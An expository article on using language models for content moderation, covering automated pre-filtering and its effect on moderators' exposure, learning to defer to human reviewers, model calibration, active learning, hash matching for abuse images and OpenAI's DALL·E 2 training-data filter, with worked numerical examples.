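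The model read a comment with the policy and answered whether it broke the rules. The researchers recorded *p*, the probability the model gave to the answer "Yes", and counted a comment as harmful when

p > T

where *T* is a cutoff they could move. Moving it trades recall against precision, so the same model and the same instructions could serve several arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the model does | Result |
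|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | Removes items that look harmless and leaves people the rest | Removed 85–99% of harmless comments while keeping 95% of harmful ones |
| Rapid escalation | Labels plainly harmful items without a reviewer | Caught 49–99.7% of harmful comments at 95% precision |
| Autonomous rating | Labels everything | Matched reviewers' labels on 90–98% of comments |
| Checking human labels | Sends disagreements to more reviewers | Disagreed with reviewers on 7.4% of comments |
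| Assistance | Highlights the words that may break a rule | Reviewers' recall rose 9 points and precision 11 |

Each range covers the four policies, and election misinformation was the easiest in every case. All results except the last come from simulated queues in which half the comments were harmful.

The disagreements cast doubt on the human labels as well as the model's. The researchers examined 400 of them, 100 from each policy. Depending on the policy, they sided with the original reviewer in 43–52% of cases and with the model in 34–49%, and lacked the context to decide the rest. For hate speech, they sided with the model slightly more often. For example, the model caught a comment containing "88", a neo-Nazi code that the reviewer seemed to have missed. The researchers weren't trained reviewers, so their judgments are also open to doubt.

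The assistance result came from live work. Reviewers who had volunteered for the feature saw possible violations highlighted for two weeks, and the researchers compared their accuracy with their own results from the previous two weeks. Each period covered a little over 500 items. The gains are large, but part of them could come from easier items, extra attention or practice, because no comparison group worked unaided during the same two weeks. Reviewers still spent about as long with the material as before, and highlighting can bias them toward agreeing with the model.

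Accurate human labels mattered even for a model that had not been trained on them. The instructions for the most accurate version included five earlier comments similar to the one under review, each with a reviewer's verdict. When the researchers reversed one of those five verdicts, the larger model's accuracy fell by 2.2 points for hate speech and 4.5 points for violent extremism, the smallest and largest drops. Compared with using a fixed set of hand-picked examples, accuracy was 4.6 points lower for election misinformation, and 7.2 points lower with a smaller model. A reviewer's mistake on one comment can therefore cause mistakes on later comments like it.

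Thomas and colleagues used two versions of PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023. Current models are far more capable, although the task on which *Which Words a Model Fears* found near-human agreement was simpler than applying a hate speech policy. Thomas and colleagues also proposed a layered design, with a cheap first pass followed by a more careful model, and OpenAI now screens self-harm and biology content in much this way.

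Anthropic took pre-filtering even further when it used a model to search its contractors' chats for biological weapons work, leaving people almost nothing to read. Staff checked only the transcripts that the model flagged, so the search provides no estimate of how many relevant ones the model missed.

### What a pre-filter leaves for people

Thomas and colleagues also tried pre-filtering on a real queue of user reports at Google. Users often report things that break no rule, and reviewers had found about 90% of the reports in this queue to be harmless. The model labeled a random sample of 2,700 items over 30 days, while reviewers still decided every case. The team estimated that the model could have removed 41.5% of the queue while keeping 95.1% of the harmful items.

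Those percentages are easier to judge as numbers of items. Suppose a queue holds 10,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful, about the same share as in Google's queue. The filter removes 4,150 items. At 95.1% recall, it keeps 951 of the harmful ones and wrongly removes 49. The other 4,101 items it removes are harmless. People now see 5,850 items, of which 951 are harmful:

951 / 5,850 ≈ 16%

Before the filter, 10% of what reviewers saw was harmful. The filter has cut their reading by 40%, but they still see 95% of the disturbing material.

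Filtering can even increase moderators' exposure to disturbing material. If the same staff review 10,000 items from the filtered queue, they will see about 1,626 harmful items instead of 1,000. Thomas and colleagues present this extra capacity as a benefit, and it does benefit users, because reviewers find more of the violations. But a moderator on a fixed daily quota will see 63% more disturbing items per shift. A platform could instead use the saved time to shorten shifts or employ fewer people. The higher share of harmful items may also affect how reviewers judge what they see.

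A better model would further concentrate the harmful material that people see. Suppose it started with 9,000 harmless items and 1,000 harmful ones, removed 90% of the harmless items and kept 99% of the harmful ones. People would see 900 harmless items and 990 harmful ones, so more than half of their work would be disturbing.

| Arrangement (10,000 items, 1,000 harmful) | Items people see | Harmful items people see | Share harmful |
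|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Google's estimate | 5,850 | 951 | 16% |
| Hypothetical better filter | 1,890 | 990 | 52% |

The figure of 49 missed items is also uncertain. If a tenth of Google's sample was harmful, the recall estimate rests on about 270 harmful items, of which the model missed about 13. With so few misses, the true recall could easily be two or three points higher or lower, so the number missed in the example could be anywhere from about 25 to 75.

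The live result was also much weaker than the simulation. The live model filtered out 46% of harmless items (4,101 of 9,000), compared with at least 85% at about the same recall in the simulated queues. It had to apply more than 20 policies at once, and in earlier tests, combining four had reduced the larger model's accuracy by between 2 and 14 points. To avoid missing violations, the team had also simplified the rules in ways that made them too broad. For example, a ban on demeaning someone because of their race could become a ban on mentioning their race at all. Such rules are sensible when people check whatever the model flags, but they would be a poor basis for deleting posts automatically.

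### Labeling plainly harmful items without a reviewer

The model can spare people the disturbing material only if it labels the plainly harmful items itself. Thomas and colleagues call this rapid escalation and suggest it could reduce the emotional burden on reviewers. It needs high precision but can tolerate low recall, because any harmful item the model misses stays in the queue for a person to review.

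At 95% precision, these models could label 83% of the violent extremism, 61% of the hate speech and 49% of the harassment. At 99%, they could still label 41.5% of the extremism (coincidentally the same figure as for the live pre-filter), but no cutoff achieved that precision for hate speech or harassment. The researchers suspect that mistakes in the human labels were partly responsible for the low precision, because when a model correctly flags a comment the reviewer missed, the flag is counted as an error.

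Those figures are also too optimistic for a real queue, because precision depends on how much harmless material there is to get wrong. Take the 99% cutoff for violent extremism. In a simulated queue of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless comments, the model labels 415 of the harmful ones correctly and wrongly flags about 4 harmless ones. A queue like Google's has nine harmless items for each harmful one, so the same error rate produces about 38 false flags:

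415 / (415 + 38) ≈ 92%

Precision falls more at the 95% cutoff, to 68%. That cutoff catches 825 harmful comments, but its mistakes rise from about 43 to about 383. This assumes the harmless items in the two queues are equally easy to mistake for harmful ones. A platform that chose its cutoff on a balanced test set and then applied it to user reports could delete far more legitimate posts than it expected.

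If the model labels those 415 items in the earlier example after pre-filtering, people see 536 harmful items, about half as many as with no filter. They still see about 4,860 harmless ones, so the harmful share is back to 10%. The exact numbers are only illustrative, because the example applies a figure for one policy to a queue with many. But it shows that pre-filtering and auto-labeling work well together. They save reviewers time by removing harmless items and protect them by removing plainly harmful ones, and the mix that reviewers see can stay close to what it was.

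The consequences of wrongly labeling content "harmful" depend on how the label is used. On a platform, the error removes someone's post, and Thomas and colleagues advise against sending that person's appeal to the same model. In a training set, it can train a chatbot to refuse harmless requests that resemble the mislabeled one. A developer gathering training examples can discard anything the model labels with low confidence, but a platform still has to resolve the real complaints in its queue.

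The items a model labels most reliably aren't necessarily the most distressing to view. The model could handle 97% of the election misinformation at 99% precision, but false claims of voter fraud rarely distress moderators. The study also covered only text, while the worst accounts from moderators concern images and video. To protect people, a platform would need to rank items by how disturbing they are as well as by how clearly they break a rule. A graphic war photograph might be very disturbing but only borderline as a violation. The forum post about recovery from self-harm presents the same problem. If a platform wants human judgment on such items, someone has to look at them, wherever it sets the cutoff.

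### Images that labelers may not lawfully view

The law also limits who can handle images of child sexual abuse. In the United States, knowingly possessing such an image is a federal crime, with no general exemption for research or AI development. A platform that learns of an apparent case must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), and the law gives the platform limited protection while it does so. The platform must also minimize the number of employees with access to the images. Moderators encounter this material in reported posts, but a developer that collected it for a gold set, or sent it to crowd workers for labeling, could be committing a crime. So could a red team that tries to make an image model produce it.

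Platforms therefore rely heavily on matching uploads against known files. A trained analyst at an authorized organization, such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, looks at an image and confirms that it is illegal. Software turns the image into a hash, a short string of numbers that identifies it. The organization shares a list of these hashes but not the images. When a user uploads a picture, the platform computes its hash and checks it against the list, so it can block and report a match without its own staff seeing the picture.

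An ordinary cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which the company developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, is the best known. Meta's open-source PDQ is easier to explain. It reduces each image to 256 ones and zeros, and the software counts the positions at which two hashes differ. Two unrelated pictures differ at about 128 positions, as two series of coin flips would. Meta suggests treating a difference of 31 or fewer as a match:

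d(h₁, h₂) ≤ 31

Raising that cutoff catches more heavily edited copies but also produces more false matches, the same trade between recall and precision as before.

Hash matching applies one human judgment to every later copy of a file. This works for child sexual abuse images because they are illegal regardless of where they appear or how they are captioned. The reasoning is weaker for a similar database of terrorist images that Thomas and colleagues mention. A recruiter and a news organization may post the same picture of an attack, and the hash is identical in both cases, so a person or a model still has to judge the context.

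The method also can't recognize material that isn't on the list, such as a new photograph, a newly generated image or a written description. A large enough crop or edit can keep a known picture from matching. Classifiers can flag likely new cases, but someone with legal authority has to confirm each one before its hash is added to the list.

In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of image links that developers had used to train image generators. Hash matching found hundreds of known abuse images. He then looked for other entries that resembled those matches, and outside organizations with the authority to check such images verified the new candidates. Very few people saw the images under this procedure, but some still had to.

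## Sending low-confidence cases to people

If people can review only part of a queue, a platform needs a rule for choosing which part. The usual rule is deferral, in which the model labels the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. But a rule based only on confidence ignores how serious a mistake would be, what a review costs, and how often the person would be right.

### When a review is worth its cost

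The idea goes back at least to 1970, when Chow studied how a classifier's accuracy changes as it declines to judge more items. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes the framework that grew out of this work. If every mistake carries a penalty of 1 and every declined item carries a fixed penalty *c*, the classifier should label an item only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. For example, if the penalty for sending an item to a reviewer is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the classifier needs at least 90% confidence to label the item itself.

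Sending cases to people based only on the model's confidence ignores that reviewers make mistakes too, and make more of them on some items than on others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore compared the model's expected loss with the person's, an approach they called learning to defer. In their example, a model is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment, but if the doctor is even worse, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if reviewers are biased against some group of users, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's posts.

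Mozannar and Sontag also allow for an extra cost of asking the expert, *c(x)*, which can differ from item to item. The full rule is to send item *x* to a person when

expected loss of the model's label > *c(x)* + expected loss of the person's label

The term *c(x)* covers the reviewer's time. The harm to the reviewer from viewing the item also fits naturally in this term, so a beheading video can have a much higher *c(x)* than a rude comment.

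### Why the cases worth reviewing do not center on 50%

Suppose that missing a harmful item counts as a loss of 20, wrongly flagging a harmless one as a loss of 1, and a review as a loss of 0.4. Assume for now that reviewers are never wrong. If the model's estimated probability of harm is *p*, approving the item has an expected loss of 20*p*, and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*.

A model working alone should flag the item when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. It should therefore flag every item that scores 5%, even though 19 in 20 of them are harmless, because missing the one harmful item would be worse than raising 19 false alarms.

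With reviewers available, the model should pass an item on when even its better option costs more than a review:

min(20*p*, 1 − *p*) > 0.4

The first term exceeds 0.4 when *p* is above 2%, and the second does when *p* is below 60%. So people should review cases where *p* is between 2% and 60%, while the model approves cases below that range and flags those above it.

| Probability of harm | Loss if approved | Loss if flagged | Saved by a review |
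|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.99 | −0.20 |
| 4.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 10.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 16.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

Human review is most useful when the model gives an item a 4.8% chance of being harmful. At 50%, where the model is least sure, review is barely worthwhile, because flagging the item already prevents a miss and risks only a false alarm, which is a fairly small loss. If a miss and a false alarm each counted as a loss of 1, people should review items between 40% and 60%, the range most people would expect "uncertain cases" to mean. When misses are much worse than false alarms, a platform that sends reviewers the items closest to 50% wastes much of their time.

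Exposure harm narrows the range in which people should review items. If looking at a graphic item adds 0.3 to the loss from reviewing it, the range for such items shrinks to between 3.5% and 30%. If it adds 0.6, the total loss from review is 1.0, and people should review none of them because the model's expected loss never exceeds 0.95. The forum post about recovering from self-harm could then drop out of human review, even though human judgment seems most valuable for that kind of item. These results depend on a numerical value for reviewers' distress, which the surveys of moderators don't provide.

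If reviewers get 5% of items wrong, whether harmful or harmless, the range of probabilities worth sending to them shrinks further, from 2–60% to about 2.4–28%. Suppose items have a 40% probability of being harmful. The model would flag them all and miss no harm. A reviewer would clear most of the harmless ones but would also let through one in 20 of the harmful ones, at a cost of 20 each. Reviewers who are right 95% of the time would be good by most standards, but sending them items between 28% and 60% would make the outcome worse than letting the model flag those items.

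### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment

The theory predicts that people can improve on a model that is more accurate than they are overall, if someone can identify the items that people judge better. The most detailed test is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to users. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

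The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and reached a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of runs that agreed with this verdict, which could range from 50% to 100%. This confidence was fairly well calibrated.

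The human raters were 475 online workers without special training in fact-checking. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. About five of them rated each sentence, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time (84.7% according to an appendix). The AI rater was more accurate than either, at 87.7%.

The AI lost its advantage on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on 60.5% of them, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. In a later round, overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could see the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict.

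These percentages are easier to connect as numbers of sentences, rounded here:

| Who judged the 280 | Right on the other 1,638 | Right on the 280 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 1,513 | 169 | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| People without help | 1,513 | 200 | 1,713 (89.3%) |
| People shown evidence | 1,513 | 237 | 1,750 (91.2%) |

The last row is one sentence short of the published 91.3% because of rounding. The gain from unaided people is about 31 sentences, which looks small as a percentage because people judged only 15% of the set.

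The table also shows the limit of this approach. The AI made 236 mistakes, 125 of them among the 1,638 sentences that no person checked, so even perfect reviewers of the other 280 could have raised accuracy only to 93.5%. Lowering the confidence threshold to send more sentences to people would have been an inefficient way to catch these confident errors. The AI was right on 92% of those 1,638 sentences and the human majority on about 82%, so sending them all to people would have added more mistakes than it removed.

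Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff after seeing which cutoffs worked best on these same sentences, so the 89.3% is probably slightly too high. But a range of cutoffs below 74% also beat the AI alone, which suggests that the basic result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### Showing reviewers the model's work

The model's research on a difficult case could presumably help the person who receives it, but the model is most often wrong on these cases. Jain and colleagues divided workers into ten groups of about 72 and gave nine of them different parts of the AI's output. The tenth group worked unaided and was right 67.3% of the time on the 280 sentences, counting individual answers instead of majority votes.

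The only help that clearly improved on that was showing workers the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. These workers were right 73.3% of the time. When the AI's hidden verdict was correct, they scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided workers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

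Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at about 86%, but much worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Their overall score of 69.8% implies that they were right on only about 45% of the sentences the AI had misjudged. Over-reliance on the AI led them to give up correct judgments they would have reached alone, even though the screen warned them in several places that the AI could be mistaken. Paying other workers a bonus for accuracy didn't prevent this.

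Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, although the verdict alone had no statistically clear effect. Another group saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict, and didn't over-rely on either. But they scored 64.9%, no better than workers without help. They may have ignored the arguments, which took a lot of reading.

The 91.3% result came from a later round that used the evidence-only display and was open to people who had taken part before. Practice may therefore explain part of the improvement over the first round, when everyone was new to the task. Results from a final round support this. By then, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Combining their majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 90.3%, and adding the evidence display gave 90.5%, effectively the same.

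Among these practiced raters, the AI's full output now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A company that tested an assistant on new reviewers and kept using it for a year could therefore make its experienced staff less accurate. Routing helped throughout, so its benefit is the more reliable of the two findings.

### Does confidence pick out a moderation model's mistakes?

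Routing worked in the DeepMind study because low confidence was a good sign of error. A moderation model's confidence doesn't always indicate error this well. The AI judge in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation*, for example, was highly confident about every answer.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) had six general-purpose models decide whether to flag each of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. On average, the models were 94% confident but only 74% accurate. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including someone's description of how freeing it had been to come out to their parents. OLMo 2 7B, by contrast, flagged few harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

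Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, converts each probability to log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), divides by a fixed number *T*, and converts the result back. With *T* = 6, a typical value for these models, 99% confidence becomes 68% and 90% becomes 59%. Hu found that this reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

Correcting a model's confidence by dividing every score by the same positive number can't change which items the model is least sure about, because the items stay in the same order. An item at 99% still ranks above one at 90%. If a platform has enough reviewers for the least confident tenth of its queue, they will receive the same items before and after the correction. The correction also won't send them items that the model is confidently wrong about.

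Recalibration does matter when the platform uses cost-based cutoffs like those in the earlier example. An overconfident model might give a post a 1% chance of being harmful, below the 2% limit for review, and approve it. At *T* = 6 that 1% becomes 32%, so a person should review the post. A platform would need to fit *T* on its own queue, because a value that suits a test set where half the items are harmful may be badly wrong for a queue where only a tenth are.

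To test how useful the ranking was, Hu removed the half of the items each model was least confident about, as if people had reviewed them, and counted the errors in the rest. The average error rate fell from 26% to 15%. Gemma 2 9B's rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo was still wrong on 24.7% of the items it labeled alone. OLMo was one of the two best-calibrated models before any correction, so good average calibration evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's errors will be among the low-confidence items sent to reviewers.

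Most of these models are small and newer ones have long overtaken them, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The difference between calibration and ranking is mathematical, so it still applies to newer models. Hu could rank the open models' answers by the probability of the answer token (the piece of text giving the verdict), which identified errors better than their stated confidence did. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model that missed 19% of the harmful items, doesn't expose those probabilities, so a developer has to rely on its stated confidence or find another signal.

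One alternative is to ask the same question in several ways. *CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gave ChatGPT seven versions of each labeling prompt, such as a true-or-false question and a multiple-choice question, and sent the items on which its answers varied most to people. This usually worked better than asking ChatGPT for a confidence score. On one news-sorting task, it gave 94% of the items a confidence of 80% or more, so the scores did little to separate good labels from bad. Repeating an identical prompt was much less useful, because the model mostly gave the same answer.

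Another option is to train a second model to predict when the first is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at the company Zefr, does this by combining token probabilities, stated confidence and a flag for unclear cases. In a test with GPT-4o mini on about 900 text judgments, of which 150 were wrong, the best rule based on raw probabilities sent 331 to people, while the trained predictor sent 148.

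It is less clear than the paper suggests whether either rule saves money. The paper's cost formula counts the benefit of each caught mistake twice, so the item counts are more informative than the dollar totals. Bachar and colleagues put the price of a review at about 64% of the price of a mistake, so reviews pay for themselves only if the model got at least 64% of the reviewed items wrong. The raw rule must have fallen short, since at most 150 of its 331 items (45%) were mistakes. Estimated from the published figures, roughly two-thirds of the predictor's 148 items were mistakes, so it just about broke even. On a set of short videos, only 45 of the 80 items the predictor sent to people were mistakes (56%), so it must have lost money.

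The company estimated the cost of a mistake from the business it would lose when customers left, and used the same figure for a miss as for a false alarm. Someone who received a threat that the model had missed would probably choose a different figure, and a higher one would justify many more reviews.

### When there is no answer key

Every calculation so far assumes that someone can tell whether a label was right. This is mostly reasonable for fact-checking, where a rater who is unsure about a claim, such as how much vitamin C strawberries contain, can look it up. Some moderation questions also have answers that can be checked, such as whether "88" is a neo-Nazi code or whether a recipe for a poison would work. The DeepMind results may carry over fairly well to these questions, including the benefit of showing reviewers evidence without a verdict.

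Two reviewers can agree on every fact about a graphic account of recovering from self-harm and still disagree about whether the post should stay up. If the policy doesn't settle the matter, the "expected loss of the person's label" has no clear value, because there is no correct label to compare it with. A company can define the majority view as correct, but that makes anyone in the minority wrong by definition.

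Majority voting raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% in the first DeepMind round, since careless mistakes by different people tend to cancel out. But when people disagree about values, a vote only shows which side had more people in the sample.

Jain and colleagues, by contrast, argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions about human preferences. If so, borderline harm judgments would be the strongest case for deferring to people. But the argument applies to humanity in general, while a queue sends each item to one reviewer. That leaves open whose preferences should count, and why a contractor with 15 seconds to decide would represent them.

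The limited evidence from subjective tasks suggests caution about automating even the confident cases. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on varying mixes of human and ChatGPT labels. For sorting news by topic, ChatGPT could supply 40% of the labels without lowering the classifier's score, cutting the cost by about a third. For judging a tweet's stance on abortion or predicting whether a conversation would turn hostile, every share of ChatGPT labels they tried lowered the score, even when ChatGPT labeled only the 20% of items on which it was most consistent. The model was GPT-3.5, and a current one would surely do better. Li and colleagues also treated the human labels as correct, so their test could not have shown ChatGPT improving on them.

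A deferral system can separate cases that lack evidence from cases the policy doesn't settle. Bachar and colleagues let their models answer "yes", "no", "not enough evidence" or "the definition doesn't settle this". They propose sending the "not enough evidence" cases to senior reviewers and using the last answer to trigger a change in the policy. This seems right for borderline harm. When the policy doesn't settle a case, the next reviewer may reverse the first one's label, whereas the people who write the policy can settle the question for every similar post. But the models gave these "unclear" answers on fewer than 5% of items, so they may well miss many gaps in the policy by confidently choosing yes or no.

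### When there are too few reviewers

The cost rule selects items one at a time, regardless of whether anyone is free to review them. According to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. That is 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. Platforms typically deal with this by sending reviewers only the posts whose scores fall between two fixed cutoffs. But the number of posts and the number of reviewers on duty both vary, so the same cutoffs can create a backlog on one day and leave reviewers idle on another.

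A backlog is harmful in itself because people continue to see a bad post while it waits. Lykouris and Weng therefore made the decision depend on the length of the queue. Their rule sends a post to people when

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

Here *r* is the expected loss per period if the model's decision stands, *ℓ* is how long people will keep viewing the post, *Q* is the number of similar posts already waiting, and *β* sets the weight of potential harm relative to delay. A post that could do serious damage for weeks joins the review queue even when the queue is long, while a minor one that people will stop viewing by tomorrow joins only when the queue is short.

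In effect, a longer queue increases the burden of each review. If a backlog doubled that burden from 0.4 to 0.8 in the earlier example, the range worth reviewing would shrink from 2–60% to 4–20%. The range would narrow around 4.8%, so a busy platform that prioritized cases closest to 50% would drop the wrong ones.

Lykouris and Weng also show why the average score for a type of post can mislead. Suppose 90% of posts that use an ambiguous slang term are jokes worth keeping (−1 on a scale of harm) and 10% are serious threats (+5). The average is −0.4, well below the threshold of zero, so the model keeps them all, at an expected loss of 0.5 per post. Suppose also that half of mildly rude posts are slightly harmful (+0.1) and half are slightly worthwhile (−0.1). Their average is exactly zero, but the expected loss from keeping them all is only 0.05 per post. Reviewing the slang posts therefore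 prevents ten times as much loss per post, even though the rude posts look more borderline.

In a simulation where the number of reviewers regularly dropped from nine to two, the queue-aware rule performed close to an ideal benchmark, while rules that ignored the queue did much worse. The simulation had only two types of post, and its reviewers never made mistakes. Real reviewers might rush through a long backlog and make more mistakes, which would strengthen the case for controlling the queue but make the benefits harder to predict.

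A platform can also save reviewers' time by trying a stronger model before it asks a person. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at the furniture retailer Wayfair, where models check product photos against 11 rules. Giving the fast model time to reason raised its accuracy only from 68.0% to 69.3%, and both versions were wrong on 21% of the photos. The router helped mainly by predicting which photos both versions would get wrong and sending those to people. With 21.7% of photos going to reviewers, accuracy reached 82.8%.

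That figure counts every reviewed photo as correct. Without this assumption, we know only that the models were right on about 78% of the photos they kept. Studies in this literature often make this assumption, but for harm labels it would hide the disagreements that make a case borderline.

Limited capacity also affects the model over time, because reviewers' decisions become its training data. A type of post that never reaches reviewers produces no new labels. In another of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, a rule that considered only the immediate benefit of each review never selected any posts of one type, so the model kept misjudging them, even though 95% were harmful. Their solution was to reserve a place at the front of the queue for one post at a time, chosen for what the model could learn from its label.

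## Choosing the examples most worth an expert's label

Lykouris and Weng's reserved place is a small example of active learning, which means choosing the items whose labels should most improve the model that labels everything else. Deferral, by contrast, is meant to get a single item's label right.

The two can pick different posts. Suppose a reviewer has time for one more post, and a miss again counts as a loss of 20 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. One post is an oddly worded threat that the model gives a 4.8% chance of being harmful, and nobody is likely to word a threat that way again. The other contains a new slang phrase, and the model gives it a 50% chance of being harmful. Next month, 2,000 more posts with the same phrase will arrive.

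| | Odd threat | Slang phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the model labels this post | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Similar posts next month | 0 | 2,000 |
| Expected loss if the model labels those | 0 | 1,000 |

An expert would see the threat under deferral and the slang under active learning. One label settles all 1,000 posts only if the slang phrase means the same thing in each. A platform that uses one list of "uncertain" items for both deferral and active learning will choose badly for at least one of them.

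### The loop, step by step

MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a lecture on machine-learning data, sets out the usual procedure:

1. People label a small starting set.
2. The developer trains a classifier on those labels.
3. The classifier scores every unlabeled item, and a selection rule ranks the items by how useful a label would be.
4. People label the items at the top of the ranking.
5. The developer adds the new labels to the training set, retrains the classifier and goes back to step 3.

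The loop ends when the labeling budget runs out or the classifier reaches a target accuracy on a separate set of labeled items.

In theory this saves a lot of labeling. On the severity scale from earlier, where nobody had labeled anything between 3 and 8, an expert following the rule would label an item at 5.5 and then one in the middle of whichever half remained. Six labels would narrow the gap from 5 points to less than 0.1. In a similar example from MIT, this kind of selection finds the line in about six rounds, while random selection takes close to 100.

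The saving depends on every label being right, though. Suppose the line is at 7 and a reviewer wrongly marks the item at 5.5 harmful. Every later label request falls between 3 and 5.5, reviewers correctly answer "acceptable", and the search settles at 5.5. The filter then wrongly refuses everything from 5.5 to 7, and no further label request will expose the mistake. Random selection is slower, but it would eventually produce "acceptable" labels at 6 and 6.5.

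### Uncertainty, disagreement and diversity

The ideal rule would pick the item whose label would most reduce the classifier's future errors. To calculate that directly, a developer would have to retrain the classifier once for every possible label of every candidate. With 10,000 posts and two labels, that means 20,000 training runs to choose a single post, so developers use approximations that need less computation.

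The simplest substitute is uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, tested on news stories. It picks the items on which the classifier is least sure. One measure is the margin between the most likely label and the runner-up, where a small margin means high uncertainty:

margin = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Another is entropy, which uses the probabilities of all the labels and is higher when the classifier is less sure:

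H = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

With only two labels, both measures favor whatever is closest to 50%. That already differs from the deferral example, where review was most valuable at 4.8%. With three labels, the measures can also disagree with each other:

| | Allow | Allow with a warning | Remove | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| Post B | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.10 | 1.57 |

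Margin sampling picks post A, where a label would help separate two particular verdicts, while entropy picks post B, where the classifier has barely narrowed the options.

A score near 50% can mean that the classifier has seen too few similar posts, or that people themselves would split over this one. Comparing several classifiers helps to tell these apart. Suppose two classifiers both give one post a 50% chance of being harmful, but give another post 5% and 95%. The average is 50% for each post, so the entropy of the average is the same. A method called BALD subtracts the uncertainty that the classifiers have individually:

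score = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The post with two scores of 50% gets 1 − 1 = 0. The post with 5% and 95% gets 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, so BALD picks the second post, where a label can show which classifier is right.

Retraining a large model after every label would cost too much, so developers usually collect labels in batches. A batch of the 50 highest-scoring posts may contain only versions of the same joke. Diversity rules prevent this by choosing posts that differ from one another. Core-set selection, for example, tries to make sure every unlabeled item is similar to a labeled one. It ignores uncertainty, so other methods select for both uncertainty and diversity. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) describes a related approach to choosing training data, a Google algorithm with mathematical guarantees for picking a subset that is both useful and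 varied.

### OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, an image generator it released in 2022, on hundreds of millions of captioned images, and wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content from them first. Its team defined each category, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples of each, and trained classifiers on them. The team then used active learning to choose which other images people should label.

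To reduce false alarms, people labeled images that the current classifier had flagged. The team had set the cutoff low enough for nearly 100% recall, so the classifier also flagged many harmless images. These made up most of what labelers saw, which spared them some exposure to disturbing material. But labelers never saw images that scored below the cutoff, so their labels could not reveal what the classifier was missing.

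To find those misses, the team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labeled images, and tested each version on the images it had not seen. The tests identified known violent or sexual images that the classifiers tended to pass as harmless. Software then searched the unlabeled collection for similar images, and people labeled what it found. This search would probably have missed any kind of image that had no labeled example.

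OpenAI also favored recall when it ran the finished filter. It reasoned that it could train the model on more data later, but that removing something the model had already learned would be much harder. As a result, the filter removed about 5% of the collection, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

The removals also skewed the remaining data. OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full collection and one on the filtered collection. The filtered version produced less explicit content, as intended. But when the prompt was "a ceo", it produced almost only men, while the unfiltered version produced a smaller majority of men. Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent, a fairly small shift for such a visible effect on one prompt.

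OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in sexualized contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased. It did not test whether the choice of images for labeling had added to the classifiers' bias, so the case is better evidence about selective filtering than about selective labeling.

To correct the skew, the team trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each remaining image a weight in training:

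*w* = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, as if it appeared four times. With these weights, the changes in "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%. Weighting can only amplify images the filter kept, so it can't help if the filter removes every image of some kind.

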